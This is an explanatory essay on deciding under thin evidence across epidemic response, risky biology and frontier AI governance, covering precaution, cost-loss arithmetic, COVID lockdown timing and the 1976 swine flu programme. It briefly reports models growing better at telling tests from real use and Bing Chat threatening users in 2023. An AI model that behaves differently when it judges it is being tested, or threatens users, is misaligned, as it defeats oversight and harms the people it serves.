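# Early Warning, Expert Authority and Precaution: What Pandemics Teach About Governing AI and Synthetic Biology

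## How pandemic, biosecurity and AI rules deal with thin evidence

Health officials, research funders and technology companies sometimes have to decide whether to act against a danger before anyone can show how large it is, or whether it exists at all. A false alarm is action against a threat that does not materialise, and it costs money and damages trust. A miss is a failure to act against a threat that does materialise, and people may die as a result. Health officials have long faced this problem in controlling epidemics. It also arises in biosecurity, the effort to prevent the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous organisms, and in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI).

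On 17 May 2026, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, when laboratories had confirmed ten cases (WHO, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded experiments, disclosed in 2011, that produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus able to spread between ferrets through the air, although nobody could say how likely an escape was or how the viruses would behave in people. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, found that several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

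The ferret experiments are an example of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new properties. Most people object only to the kind that may make a pathogen more dangerous. Reasons for doing such research include studying drug resistance and developing countermeasures for future pandemics (Patrick and Barton, 2024, *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*). It is also dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results somebody could misuse to cause harm. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, is similarly dual-use, since a model that writes useful software can also help write malicious software.

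### Four steps from signal to action

In pandemic response, biosecurity and AI governance, someone must notice a signal, someone must assess it, someone with authority must decide what to do, and someone must act. The people responsible for each step differ between the fields.

| Step | Outbreaks | Risky biology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | National health ministries report cases | Researchers propose an experiment or report an accident | Companies, and a few public institutes, test a model |
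| Assessment | WHO, the affected states and outside experts | Funders and review boards | Mostly the company that built the model |
| Authority to decide | WHO's Director-General for the alarm, each state for its own measures | The funder for the money, governments for legal limits | Mostly the same company |
| Action | States | The laboratory | The same company |

The Ebola case shows how quickly the first three steps can follow one another. Both countries' health ministries confirmed outbreaks on 15 May, according to a WHO outbreak notice (2026). Two days later the Director-General declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alarm under the International Health Regulations (IHR). The IHR are the binding rules under which states report outbreaks to WHO. He did not declare a pandemic emergency, which is a higher level.

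TimesLIVE's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda health emergency of international concern* (2026) reports that, as of 16 May, one Congolese province had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and Uganda's capital had two confirmed cases. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that many more infections were going undetected. At least four health workers had died, and there was no approved vaccine or specific treatment for the virus causing the outbreak. WHO listed uncertainty about the outbreak's true size among its reasons for declaring the emergency, though an official who wanted firmer evidence could have cited the same uncertainty as a reason to wait.

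The Director-General decided before his committee of outside experts had met. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), a statement of 22 May, contains the committee's advice as temporary recommendations, which do not bind states. WHO can issue a warning, but governments are responsible for tracing contacts and protecting hospital staff.

In laboratory research, the danger may not exist until somebody creates it, so a funder and a review board can assess an experiment before there is anything to escape. Once the work begins, they depend on the people doing it for warnings. Patrick and Barton describe a graduate student at Washington University who pricked her finger in September 2016 while working alone on a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. She reported the accident only after she fell ill and was diagnosed, and NIH added it to the hundreds of incidents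 that US laboratories report each year. The accident threatened only one person, but a late report about an easily transmissible virus would be much more serious. Funders also have authority only over the work they fund, and Patrick and Barton find no comprehensive global framework covering the rest.

With frontier AI, one company can take all four steps. It runs dangerous-capability evaluations (tests of whether a model can help with, or carry out, seriously harmful tasks), judges the results, decides whether to release the model and builds the safeguards. Many companies have published frontier safety frameworks, policies that tie safeguards to the level of dangerous capability a model reaches. But a developer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that no established mechanism existed for checking that judgement before release.

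This arrangement's one real advantage is speed, because a company can withhold its own model the same day, whereas WHO must persuade governments. The disadvantage is that the company bears the losses from a delay, while much of the harm from a mistaken release would fall on other people. The company also knows things about the model that outsiders do not, so they may have trouble telling whether it decided carefully or did what suited it.

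### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the best-known guide to what to do when evidence is thin. People who invoke it sometimes mean different things, and the difference goes back to two short texts.

Governments adopted the weak version in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use remaining scientific doubt as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. A government that prefers to wait can still argue that the damage would be both minor and reversible, or that the proposed measure costs too much. The burden of proof also stays with whoever wants a restriction. The principle has since spread from environmental policy to biology. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety,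 a treaty on genetically modified organisms, invokes it in its objective, as training material from the Biosafety Clearing-House explains.

The strong version comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. In their statement, published in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if cause and effect are not fully established. They added that the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The words "serious" and "cost-effective" no longer appear. The participants wanted the change because, in their view, ordinary risk assessment gave new products the benefit of the doubt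 and left victims to prove that a product had hurt them.

Suppose a laboratory wants to alter a flu virus, and nobody knows whether the altered virus could spread among people. Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, a regulator may restrict the experiment if it can show that the benefits of doing so outweigh the drawbacks. Under the strong version, the laboratory must give good grounds for thinking the experiment is safe before it can go ahead, and until then the regulator does not have to justify stopping it.

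Much therefore depends on what a rule requires when neither side can prove its point. The strong version of the precautionary principle gives a clear answer for laboratories and AI companies, because whoever proposes the work must show that it is safe. It gives much less guidance about a natural outbreak such as the Ebola epidemic, which has no proponent who could be asked for that proof.

### The evidence dilemma

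Bengio and colleagues call the AI form of the problem the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful and may be hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

Outbreaks pose a similar problem, but waiting has different effects in the two cases. During an epidemic, case counts and laboratory results accumulate whether or not anyone has planned a study, though the disease spreads further in the meantime. With AI, time alone may not supply the evidence a policymaker wants. Bengio and colleagues report that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. For risks that may come with future capabilities, the evidence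 consists largely of modelling, controlled experiments and theory. A government could wait two years and still have much the same doubts about a newer set of models.

The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), distinguished two kinds of scheme that might ease the dilemma. In one, new evidence of risk triggers a particular safeguard. A developer can adopt this through an if-then commitment, a promise made in advance that a specified finding will lead to a specified safeguard or halt. In the other, the developer must produce evidence of safety before it releases the model. The two differ in the same way as weak and strong precaution, as the inconclusive tests of 2025 illustrate. Testers had shown neither that the models were dangerous nor that they were safe, so a strict trigger would not have gone off, but a strict demand for proof would have stopped the release. The companies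 chose an option in between and released the models with added protection.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, proposes working on some risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI) now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. AGI here means AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual tasks. The researchers concede that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but they reject waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. Their approach is sensible, but they acknowledge that safety research must speed up in parallel so that people foresee the deferred risks before they materialise, and without that, deferral amounts to the waiting they reject.

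### When a small probability is enough

A simple piece of arithmetic helps to separate the disagreements. Let *p* be the probability that harm will occur if nobody acts, *L* the loss that action would avoid in that case, and *C* the cost of acting. Then the rule is to act when

*p* × *L* > *C*

or, dividing both sides by *L*, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If acting costs 1 and would avoid a loss of 100, in whatever unit, the threshold is 1/100, or 1 per cent.

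If a decision-maker acts on 100 separate alarms, each with the same probability of being right, the total cost is 100.

| Probability of harm | False alarms in 100, on average | Total cost of acting | Total loss avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5 | 100 | 50 | Loss of 50 |
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 100 | Break-even |
| 2% | 98 | 100 | 200 | Gain of 100 |
| 10% | 90 | 100 | 1,000 | Gain of 900 |

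At the threshold, 99 alarms in 100 are false, and acting on them all does no worse than ignoring them all. At any higher probability, the rule favours action. A decision-maker facing a 2 per cent risk should act every time, because even though 98 alarms in 100 will be false, acting on them all does better overall than ignoring them. A run of false alarms therefore does not by itself show that the decisions were bad.

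One correct alarm also does not show that a decision was good. The outbreak began with ten confirmed cases and had reached 11,613, including 5,678 deaths, by 17 November 2026, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The alarm was correct, but the Director-General could not have known those numbers in May. A fair judgement of his decision has to start from the 13 samples and the unexplained deaths.

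The rule is easy to misuse, mainly because *L* is the loss that action avoids, which may be much smaller than the whole loss. If a measure would prevent only half of a loss of 100, *L* is 50 and the threshold doubles from 1 to 2 per cent. If it would prevent nothing, no probability justifies it, however terrible the threat. *C* also has to be estimated carefully, because it includes abandoned research, lost income and any damage to public trust that makes people slower to respond next time. If those raise *C* from 1 to 5 and *L* is still 100, the threshold rises to 5 per cent.

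The harder problem is that thin evidence rarely yields a value for *p*. This does not matter if informed estimates run from 3 to 30 per cent and the threshold is 1 per cent, because the government can act while the experts go on arguing. But if the estimates run from 0.1 to 5 per cent, nobody knows whether the probability is above the threshold. The decision then depends on the burden of proof, that is, on whether someone must show that the probability is above the threshold or that it is below.

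Showing that a risk is below a threshold can take a lot of evidence. Suppose a laboratory wanted to show with 95 per cent confidence, from its safety record alone, that the chance of an accident was under 1 per cent per experiment. It would need about 300 experiments in a row without an accident, assuming that the experiments were independent and equally risky. A laboratory proposing something new has no such record, and neither does a company with a new AI model.

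People who accept all of this arithmetic can still disagree about what to do. Some would act before there is proof. They argue that even a small probability of a very large loss justifies restrictions now, and that whoever creates the risk should have to show that it is acceptable. Others would wait for better evidence. They argue that early measures rest on guesses about both the danger and the remedy, and that governments should improve those guesses before imposing burdens that may be hard to reverse. A third group would prepare responses instead of predicting threats. They argue that nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough to rely on them, and that the money should go into defences that will be useful whichever threat arrives.

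## The case for acting before proof

On 26 January 2020, when little was known about the new coronavirus spreading from Wuhan, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb argued for restricting travel immediately. Their paper, *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (2020), based the case on the risk of ruin, meaning an irrecoverable loss such as extinction. Humanity faces pandemics repeatedly, so even a small chance of ruin each time eventually adds up to near certainty. If every pandemic carried a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving 100 of them would be about 37 per cent, and of surviving 500, under 1 per cent. (The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and the paper gave no such probability for the coronavirus.) The three researchers argued that governments must reduce exposure to risks of this kind and must not use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a policy with good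 results on average can still end in extinction.

They also argued that uncertainty was itself a reason to act. They thought early figures tend to be too low. A few people infect very many others, so the average number of infections per case takes a long time to settle. Deaths come weeks after diagnosis, and estimates from past epidemics don't account for the growth of air travel. They concluded that an official who knows little about a virus should restrict movement more, because reducing contact will slow the virus whatever its properties. They accepted that restrictions would cost something, but thought that failing to impose them "will eventually cost everything". Nine days later, Jeremy Konyndyk of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, published *It's time for a 'no regrets' approach to coronavirus* in the Washington Post (Konyndyk, 2020). Its title suggests that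 he made a similar call.

Under the rule from the previous section, act when *p* × *L* > *C*, Norman and colleagues justify precaution with an enormous *L*, extinction, but a small *C* can justify it too. Trisha Greenhalgh, a British primary-care researcher, and four colleagues relied on a small *C* in *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis*, published in the medical journal BMJ in April 2020. Trials had not settled whether masks worn by the public reduced infection. They argued that masks might still slow transmission substantially, at little social or economic cost, and that governments should recommend them without waiting for better trials. This argument is much easier to accept, because it fails only if masks do nothing or do harm, for example by making people careless about other precautions.

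The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reviewed the handling of COVID-19 at the request of WHO's member states. In its 2021 report, it recommended that the Director-General base declarations of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on the precautionary principle where warranted, as with respiratory infections. A declaration requires less evidence than a lockdown because it does not itself close schools.

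Mindplex's *The Big One* (2026), an essay defending precaution, treats business as usual as an activity that needs justifying, so that the burden of proof can apply even to natural outbreaks. On that view, a government that lets mass gatherings continue during a suspicious outbreak has made a choice it must explain. The essay concedes that a blunt precautionary rule would have delayed railways, x-rays and vaccines, so it reserves the precautionary principle for threats of ruin and asks that countermeasures be ready before anyone proceeds.

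### What two weeks of waiting costs

The most persuasive argument for acting before proof is how fast infections can multiply during a delay. If infections double every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies them by 2 to the power *t*/*d*. With a doubling time of three days, officials who wait 14 days let infections grow by a factor of 2 to the power 14/3, or about 25, so 100 infections become roughly 2,500.

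| Doubling time | Infections after one week's delay | Infections after two weeks' delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 times as many | 25 times as many |
| 3.7 days | 3.7 times | 14 times |
| 4.2 days | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 10 days | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |

A doubling time of three days is reasonable for some places in March 2020. The rates in *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, a study of Germany, imply a slightly shorter one. Three days is too short for the UK. A witness told the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the doubling time in mid-March had been between 3.7 and 4.2 days, so infections multiplied 10 to 14 times in a fortnight. The doubling formula also holds only while the growth rate is constant, and growth slows once people become immune or start avoiding one another.

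Officials are rarely choosing between acting now and never acting. Usually they could act now or look again next week, and the earlier rule can be adapted to that choice. Let *D* be the extra loss from waiting a week if the threat is real. Acting now costs *C* in every case. Waiting costs nothing if the threat proves false and *C* + *D* if it proves real, so acting now is better when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

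The threshold is 25 per cent if *D* is three times *C*, so waiting will often be sensible, but it falls to about 3 per cent if *D* is 30 times *C*. This calculation makes waiting look better than it is, because it assumes that one week settles the question completely and that the measure is no more burdensome when it comes late.

Waiting a week often resolves very little uncertainty. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, a modelling paper, acknowledges that delaying a measure to learn more can bring the greatest expected benefit, but adds that an epidemic growing as fast as early COVID-19 leaves effectively no time to learn. Requiring strong evidence also takes time. The same witness told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that one research group had published an estimate of the virus's fatality rate on 11 February 2020. The government's modelling advisers wanted comparable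 estimates from several independent groups and did not include a figure in their consensus statement until after 1 March.

### Studies that put a price on delay

Several groups have estimated what earlier action would have achieved. They fit a model to the actual epidemic, move the control measures to an earlier date, and run the model again.

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, modelled how earlier measures would have changed the spread of COVID-19 in US counties between 15 March and 3 May 2020. Their model linked many local populations by the movement of people between them, and they fitted it to reported infections, reported deaths and mobility data. They concluded that taking the same measures one to two weeks earlier could have averted substantial numbers of cases and deaths. According to a later English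 study, a preprint estimated that acting one week earlier would have reduced reported infections by 57 per cent and reported deaths by 54 per cent. These exact percentages deserve little weight, because the researchers' university revised its counterfactual numbers when the journal version came out.

Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections* also examined a slow response to a second rise in infections. In its scenarios, the country relaxed its restrictions from 4 May and brought them back two or three weeks later. Waiting three weeks instead of two could mean 214,545 more confirmed cases and 23,110 more deaths by 1 July.

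There are two detailed estimates for England. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, modelled seven regions, treating care homes and hospitals separately, and fitted the model to deaths, tests, hospital admissions and blood surveys. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, which cites the American preprint, used a much simpler method, estimating the daily growth of confirmed cases before and after each set of measures and then moving the dates on which growth changed.

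| Estimate for England | Deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knock and colleagues, actual timing, to 1 July | 48,600 | |
| Knock and colleagues, one week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Knock and colleagues, one week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |
| Arnold and colleagues, actual timing, to 1 June | 46,393 | 33,758 to 61,397 |
| Arnold and colleagues, one week earlier | 11,998 | 8,883 to 14,836 |

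Both groups find that a week made a very large difference, but they disagree about how large. Arnold and colleagues' interval for action a week earlier lies entirely below Knock and colleagues'. Arnold and colleagues stopped counting a month sooner, which explains some of the gap, but too few people died in June to explain most of it. Each interval covers the uncertainty within one model but not the possibility that the model is wrong.

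Drawing on work by Knock and colleagues, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* concluded that the lockdown of 23 March should have come a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. That figure is the difference between 48,600 deaths with the actual lockdown date and 25,600 with the earlier one. Applying the same subtraction to the ends of the uncertainty interval shows that the reduction could be anywhere from about 10,000 to about 33,000 deaths.

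In February 2026 the UK's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected to how the Inquiry had presented the figure. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, it said the executive summary was wrong to claim that modelling had "established" the reduction. It had also learned from Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the scenario brought forward both the compulsory lockdown and the voluntary measures announced on 16 March, whereas the Inquiry had described the reduction as the effect of an earlier lockdown alone. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive. He stood by the finding on timing, which he said rested on all the evidence, and pointed out that the published paper had not made the point about voluntary measures clear.

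### What the models cannot separate

Arnold and colleagues' result follows almost directly from the delay arithmetic. They estimated that cases grew by a factor of 1.21 a day before the measures took effect. Seven days at that rate multiplies cases by 3.8, so removing those seven days should cut cases by about 74 per cent, which is the reduction they report. The estimate therefore depends on the assumptions that growth would have continued at that rate and that the government's measures ended it.

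The second assumption is the weaker one, because frightened people stay at home without being told to. In Arnold and colleagues' data, the daily growth factor fell from 1.21 to 1.06 after the voluntary measures and to 0.96 after the lockdown. Most of the slowing came before the lockdown took effect, although at 1.06 cases would still have doubled about every 12 days. These figures don't show how much of the first drop was due to official advice and how much to the news. If a government had acted a week earlier, the public would also have seen fewer deaths and might have been less willing to comply. Some modellers state the problem openly, as in *Evaluating the strategies to control SARS-CoV-2 Delta variant spread in New Caledonia*, where the scenario without a lockdown assumes that people would not have reduced their contacts at all.

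The count also stops on 1 July, so it leaves out any deaths that an earlier lockdown would only have postponed. Knock and colleagues warn that locking down earlier would have left fewer people immune, which could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions had also come earlier.

A writer in UnHerd (2025) went further, calling the 23,000 figure "simply not credible" and citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID deaths by just over 3 per cent on average, and a study that found no lower excess deaths in countries that locked down earlier. These findings count against confident general claims for compulsory lockdowns. They contradict the English models less directly than the critic suggests, because an average across countries does not estimate the effect of acting a week earlier in England while cases were doubling every four days, and because the English scenario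 also moved voluntary measures earlier. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of orders, treated as a continuous variable, changed the time to peak cases and deaths by only about a day, though the regions that acted late took much longer to reach their peaks.

The evidence is strong enough to conclude that a week mattered a great deal in March 2020, but not to estimate reliably how many lives were saved or to attribute them to the legal order.

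### Acting in order to get evidence about AI

The best-known argument of this kind about AI is more modest than Norman and colleagues'. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* in reply to politicians, academics and investors who wanted firm evidence before any far-reaching regulation. They agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that the available evidence is skewed and that waiting will not correct it.

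Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing, because the records could later be used against them in court. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and a technology can have a clean record until its first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before its own. Much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they have funded.

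Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's defence. They quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and compare his words with a 2024 letter from members of Congress about an AI bill. The resemblance is uncomfortable, but it proves less than they want because strong evidence already showed by 1965 that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas the evidence on catastrophic AI risk is still thin. People who sincerely doubt that risk would also use much the same words as those who only want to delay action.

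Their better argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing information.

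They list 15 goals, among them registering frontier models with a government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine and partly met five, while the UK and the US each had only one in place, a government AI institute. They argue that if a registration rule covers the wrong company, the result is some unnecessary paperwork. They also argue that reporting duties would lead to heavier regulation, as some fear, only if policymakers concluded from the information that it was needed.

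Casper and colleagues' claim that process rules impose light burdens is convincing for registration, but less so for independent risk assessments, which take time and require access to valuable systems. They support the claim mainly by noting that large developers have already promised similar work, but smaller developers may not have. Still, process rules suit cases where estimates of *p* fall on both sides of the threshold, because they impose relatively little burden and could narrow the range of estimates.

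### Whether the premises hold

Acting before proof makes most sense when harm grows fast, the loss cannot be undone, and early action is less burdensome than late action. Fast growth is well established for early COVID-19, but not every outbreak grows fast. The case count in the 2026 Ebola epidemic doubled only about once every 18 days between May and November, and the true pace was probably slower, because the first count missed many infections. Casper and colleagues give no measured growth rate for harm from AI. Models are improving quickly, but a more capable model does not cause a predictable number of injuries the way an infected person causes new infections, so the 25-fold figure has no AI equivalent.

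Deaths are irreversible, which is enough to justify acting before proof in most outbreak decisions. Norman and colleagues make a stronger claim, that repeated pandemics lead to extinction, but this has not been demonstrated. They also hold that early death rates are too low, yet these can be far too high. In England, deaths by 1 June 2020 came to 29 per cent of the laboratory-confirmed cases counted by Arnold and colleagues. Knock and colleagues estimated that about 1 per cent of all infected people died early in the first wave. The first figure is much higher because testing had missed most infections. With AI, the clearest irreversible step is the leak or publication of a powerful model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, since nobody can recall every copy. It is much less certain that a leak would lead to disaster. Scientists who warn about mirror life, hypothetical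 organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, also base their case on irreversibility, though no such organism exists yet.

The claim that acting early is less burdensome than acting late has some support for outbreaks, though it comes from models. Arnold and colleagues estimated that acting a week earlier would have cut England's time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35, and the Inquiry thought that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. Neither comparison includes the burden of restrictions imposed against outbreaks that would have died out anyway. For AI, keeping records and reporting incidents early is probably less burdensome than waiting, because it is easier to record events as they happen than to reconstruct them after an accident. Nobody has shown the same for limits on what developers may build or release, and an early limit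 may target the wrong danger.

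## The case for waiting for better evidence

The case for early action assumes that officials can tell which choice is the cautious one. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that they often cannot, because regulating and leaving things alone both create risks. He rejected the strong version of the precautionary principle because "it leads in no direction at all". A principle that forbids creating risks forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between.

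A regulator that demands years of extra trials for a new medicine protects patients from a drug that might harm them, but if the drug works, patients may die waiting for it. Halting risky virus research, as the US government has done, may prevent an accident but may also delay a vaccine. The people harmed by a restriction are usually harder to identify than the victims of an accident, so officials can easily overlook them.

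Waiting also harms people, however, so Sunstein's argument does not favour it. The argument implies only that officials must compare the harms of acting with those of waiting, as they would under the cost-loss rule. Anyone who wants to wait must also show, for example, that better evidence will come in time to be useful, that early measures are hard to undo, or that false alarms make people less willing to respond to the next warning.

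In March 2020, John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, thought better evidence was worth having before long lockdowns. *A fiasco in the making?* (Ioannidis, 2020) warned that COVID-19 might prove a "once-in-a-century evidence fiasco" because nobody knew how many people had caught the virus. He estimated that anywhere from 0.05 to 1 per cent of infected Americans could die. At the low end, the disease would be no worse than seasonal flu, and he compared locking down the world against it to an elephant jumping off a cliff to escape a house cat. He wanted governments to test random samples of the population. He also wrote that the consequences of locking down for months or years were "entirely unknown" (reprinted in MedicalBrief).

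The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch replied within days. In the extract published in KFF Health News' *Different Takes*, he called Ioannidis "absolutely right" about the poor data, but his title was *We Know Enough Now To Act Decisively Against Covid-19*. Lipsitch had the stronger argument on this point. Knock and colleagues later put the fatality rate in England's first wave at about 1 per cent, the top of Ioannidis's range. Nobody knew that in March, but people did know that infections were doubling every few days, so waiting several weeks for a survey would have allowed many more infections.

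Governments could also impose restrictions and run surveys at the same time. The UK's Office for National Statistics began testing a random sample of households in late April 2020, about five weeks after the lockdown started. Ioannidis was right that such surveys were urgent, and his concern about long lockdowns remained reasonable once the first emergency measures were in place and officials had to decide how long to keep them.

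### The 1976 swine flu programme

The case that best supports waiting began at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, where respiratory illness spread among recruits in January 1976. Most flu cases came from a common strain, but laboratories found a swine flu virus in five soldiers, including one who died on 4 February. The virus was similar to the one experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that the virus hospitalised or killed 13 soldiers, and estimates from blood tests that about 230 recruits caught it. The patients investigators interviewed had not been near pigs, so the virus was evidently passing from person to person.

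The outbreak also ended quickly. The last known patient entered hospital on 9 February, and laboratories never isolated the virus outside the base.

On 10 March the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, discussed the outbreak with its outside advisers on vaccination. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), an inquiry commissioned by the US health secretary, found that most of the participants privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent but did not compare their estimates at the meeting. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus, and many experts believed, on the evidence of three or four pandemics, that a new one came roughly every 11 years.

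The advisers also faced a deadline. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in fertilised eggs, and they had just finished the next season's supply. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that the industry would normally have slaughtered its roosters at that point and been unable to resume production for several months. David Sencer, then the CDC's director, recommended making enough vaccine for the whole population and giving it to everyone. He wrote in his memo that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. President Gerald Ford announced the programme that month, with the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin beside him.

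One adviser, Russell Alexander, wanted to wait for more evidence before injecting anyone. He asked, in effect, what findings would make the government change course, but the committee never answered him.

The evidence for a pandemic then grew weaker. Dowdle (2006), in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, recalls that when WHO's consultants met on 7 April, nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere else in the world. In April and May a panel of 15 American scientists put the probability of further outbreaks at 10 per cent. They also thought an epidemic would more likely resemble the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968 than that of 1918. An editorial in *Nature* urged caution about stockpiling and vaccination.

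The programme continued anyway. Vaccinations began on 1 October, after delays over children's doses and manufacturers' demands that the government cover claims for side effects. Health workers vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, by Sencer and Millar's figures. Doctors then reported that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed. A new health secretary dismissed Sencer in February 1977.

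A national count, *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979), identified 1,098 patients who fell ill between October and January, 532 of whom had recently been vaccinated. Allowing for those who would have become ill anyway, the investigators estimated just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or nearly 450 cases among 45 million people. Neustadt and Fineberg's estimate of one death per two million vaccinations implies about 22 deaths, compared with one soldier killed by the virus.

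### What went wrong in 1976

These numbers do not show that vaccinating was worse than doing nothing. Suppose that in a pandemic the vaccine would have saved 10,000 of the people who received it. Setting 22 deaths against 10,000 gives a threshold of about 0.2 per cent, and even the most doubtful of the usual private estimates was ten times that. (The 10,000 is only an illustration, and the sum leaves out money, non-fatal illness and trust.)

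But the government could also have made the vaccine and stored it. Neustadt and Fineberg's closing chapter, *Reflections*, argues that the egg deadline applied only to manufacturing, and that Sencer was wrong to tie the decision to vaccinate people to the same deadline. He could have made mass vaccination depend on a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Some leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that, if the vaccine had already been made, they could have vaccinated people within two months of the virus reappearing.

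Sencer and Millar reply that officials feared the virus would spread faster than any vaccination campaign. The objection is serious because an epidemic can infect many people in two months, and the sceptics never had to prove that they could act that fast. But by October nobody had found the virus spreading beyond the base, so the case for starting vaccinations was much weaker than it had been in March. Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to begin is open to serious question, though they maintain that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake. The flu specialist Edwin Kilbourne, one of the strongest supporters of immediate vaccination, defended his advice in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* as the best use of the available science in an unprecedented situation.

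Neustadt and Fineberg blamed the way officials decided more than the fear of a pandemic. Specialists were too confident in theories built on little evidence, and some were eager to prove the value of preventive medicine. They committed the government in March to more than it had to decide then, and made no plans to reconsider. One adviser explained the logic with a grid showing a pandemic or none, with or without a vaccination programme. He counted only a pandemic without a programme as avoidable harm, which set the cost of acting, *C* in the cost-loss rule, at zero.

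Once President Ford had announced the vaccination plan, it was hard to change. He had named no condition for stopping except the disappearance of the threat, and his advisers kept telling him that a pandemic was still possible, though they called the probability unknown. The 1976 case therefore supports the claim that early measures are hard to reverse, but the officials were partly responsible for the difficulty. Ordering the vaccine early was sensible, but they were wrong to treat the order as a decision to use it.

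### The 2009 pandemic

In spring 2009 another flu virus of swine origin, a new type of H1N1, spread through Mexico and the United States. WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared the first PHEIC on 25 April. On 11 June, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, she announced that a pandemic had begun. Several European governments had vaccine purchase contracts that took effect once WHO declared a pandemic, and many were later left with doses they did not need.

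The illness was mild for most people. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but they tested only a small share of those who died. In a 2012 paper in The Lancet Infectious Diseases, Dawood, Iuliano and colleagues estimated between 151,700 and 575,400 deaths in the first year, most of them among people under 65. "False alarm" is therefore a poor description of 2009. The virus spread around the world, as WHO had warned, but it was less deadly than many people had feared.

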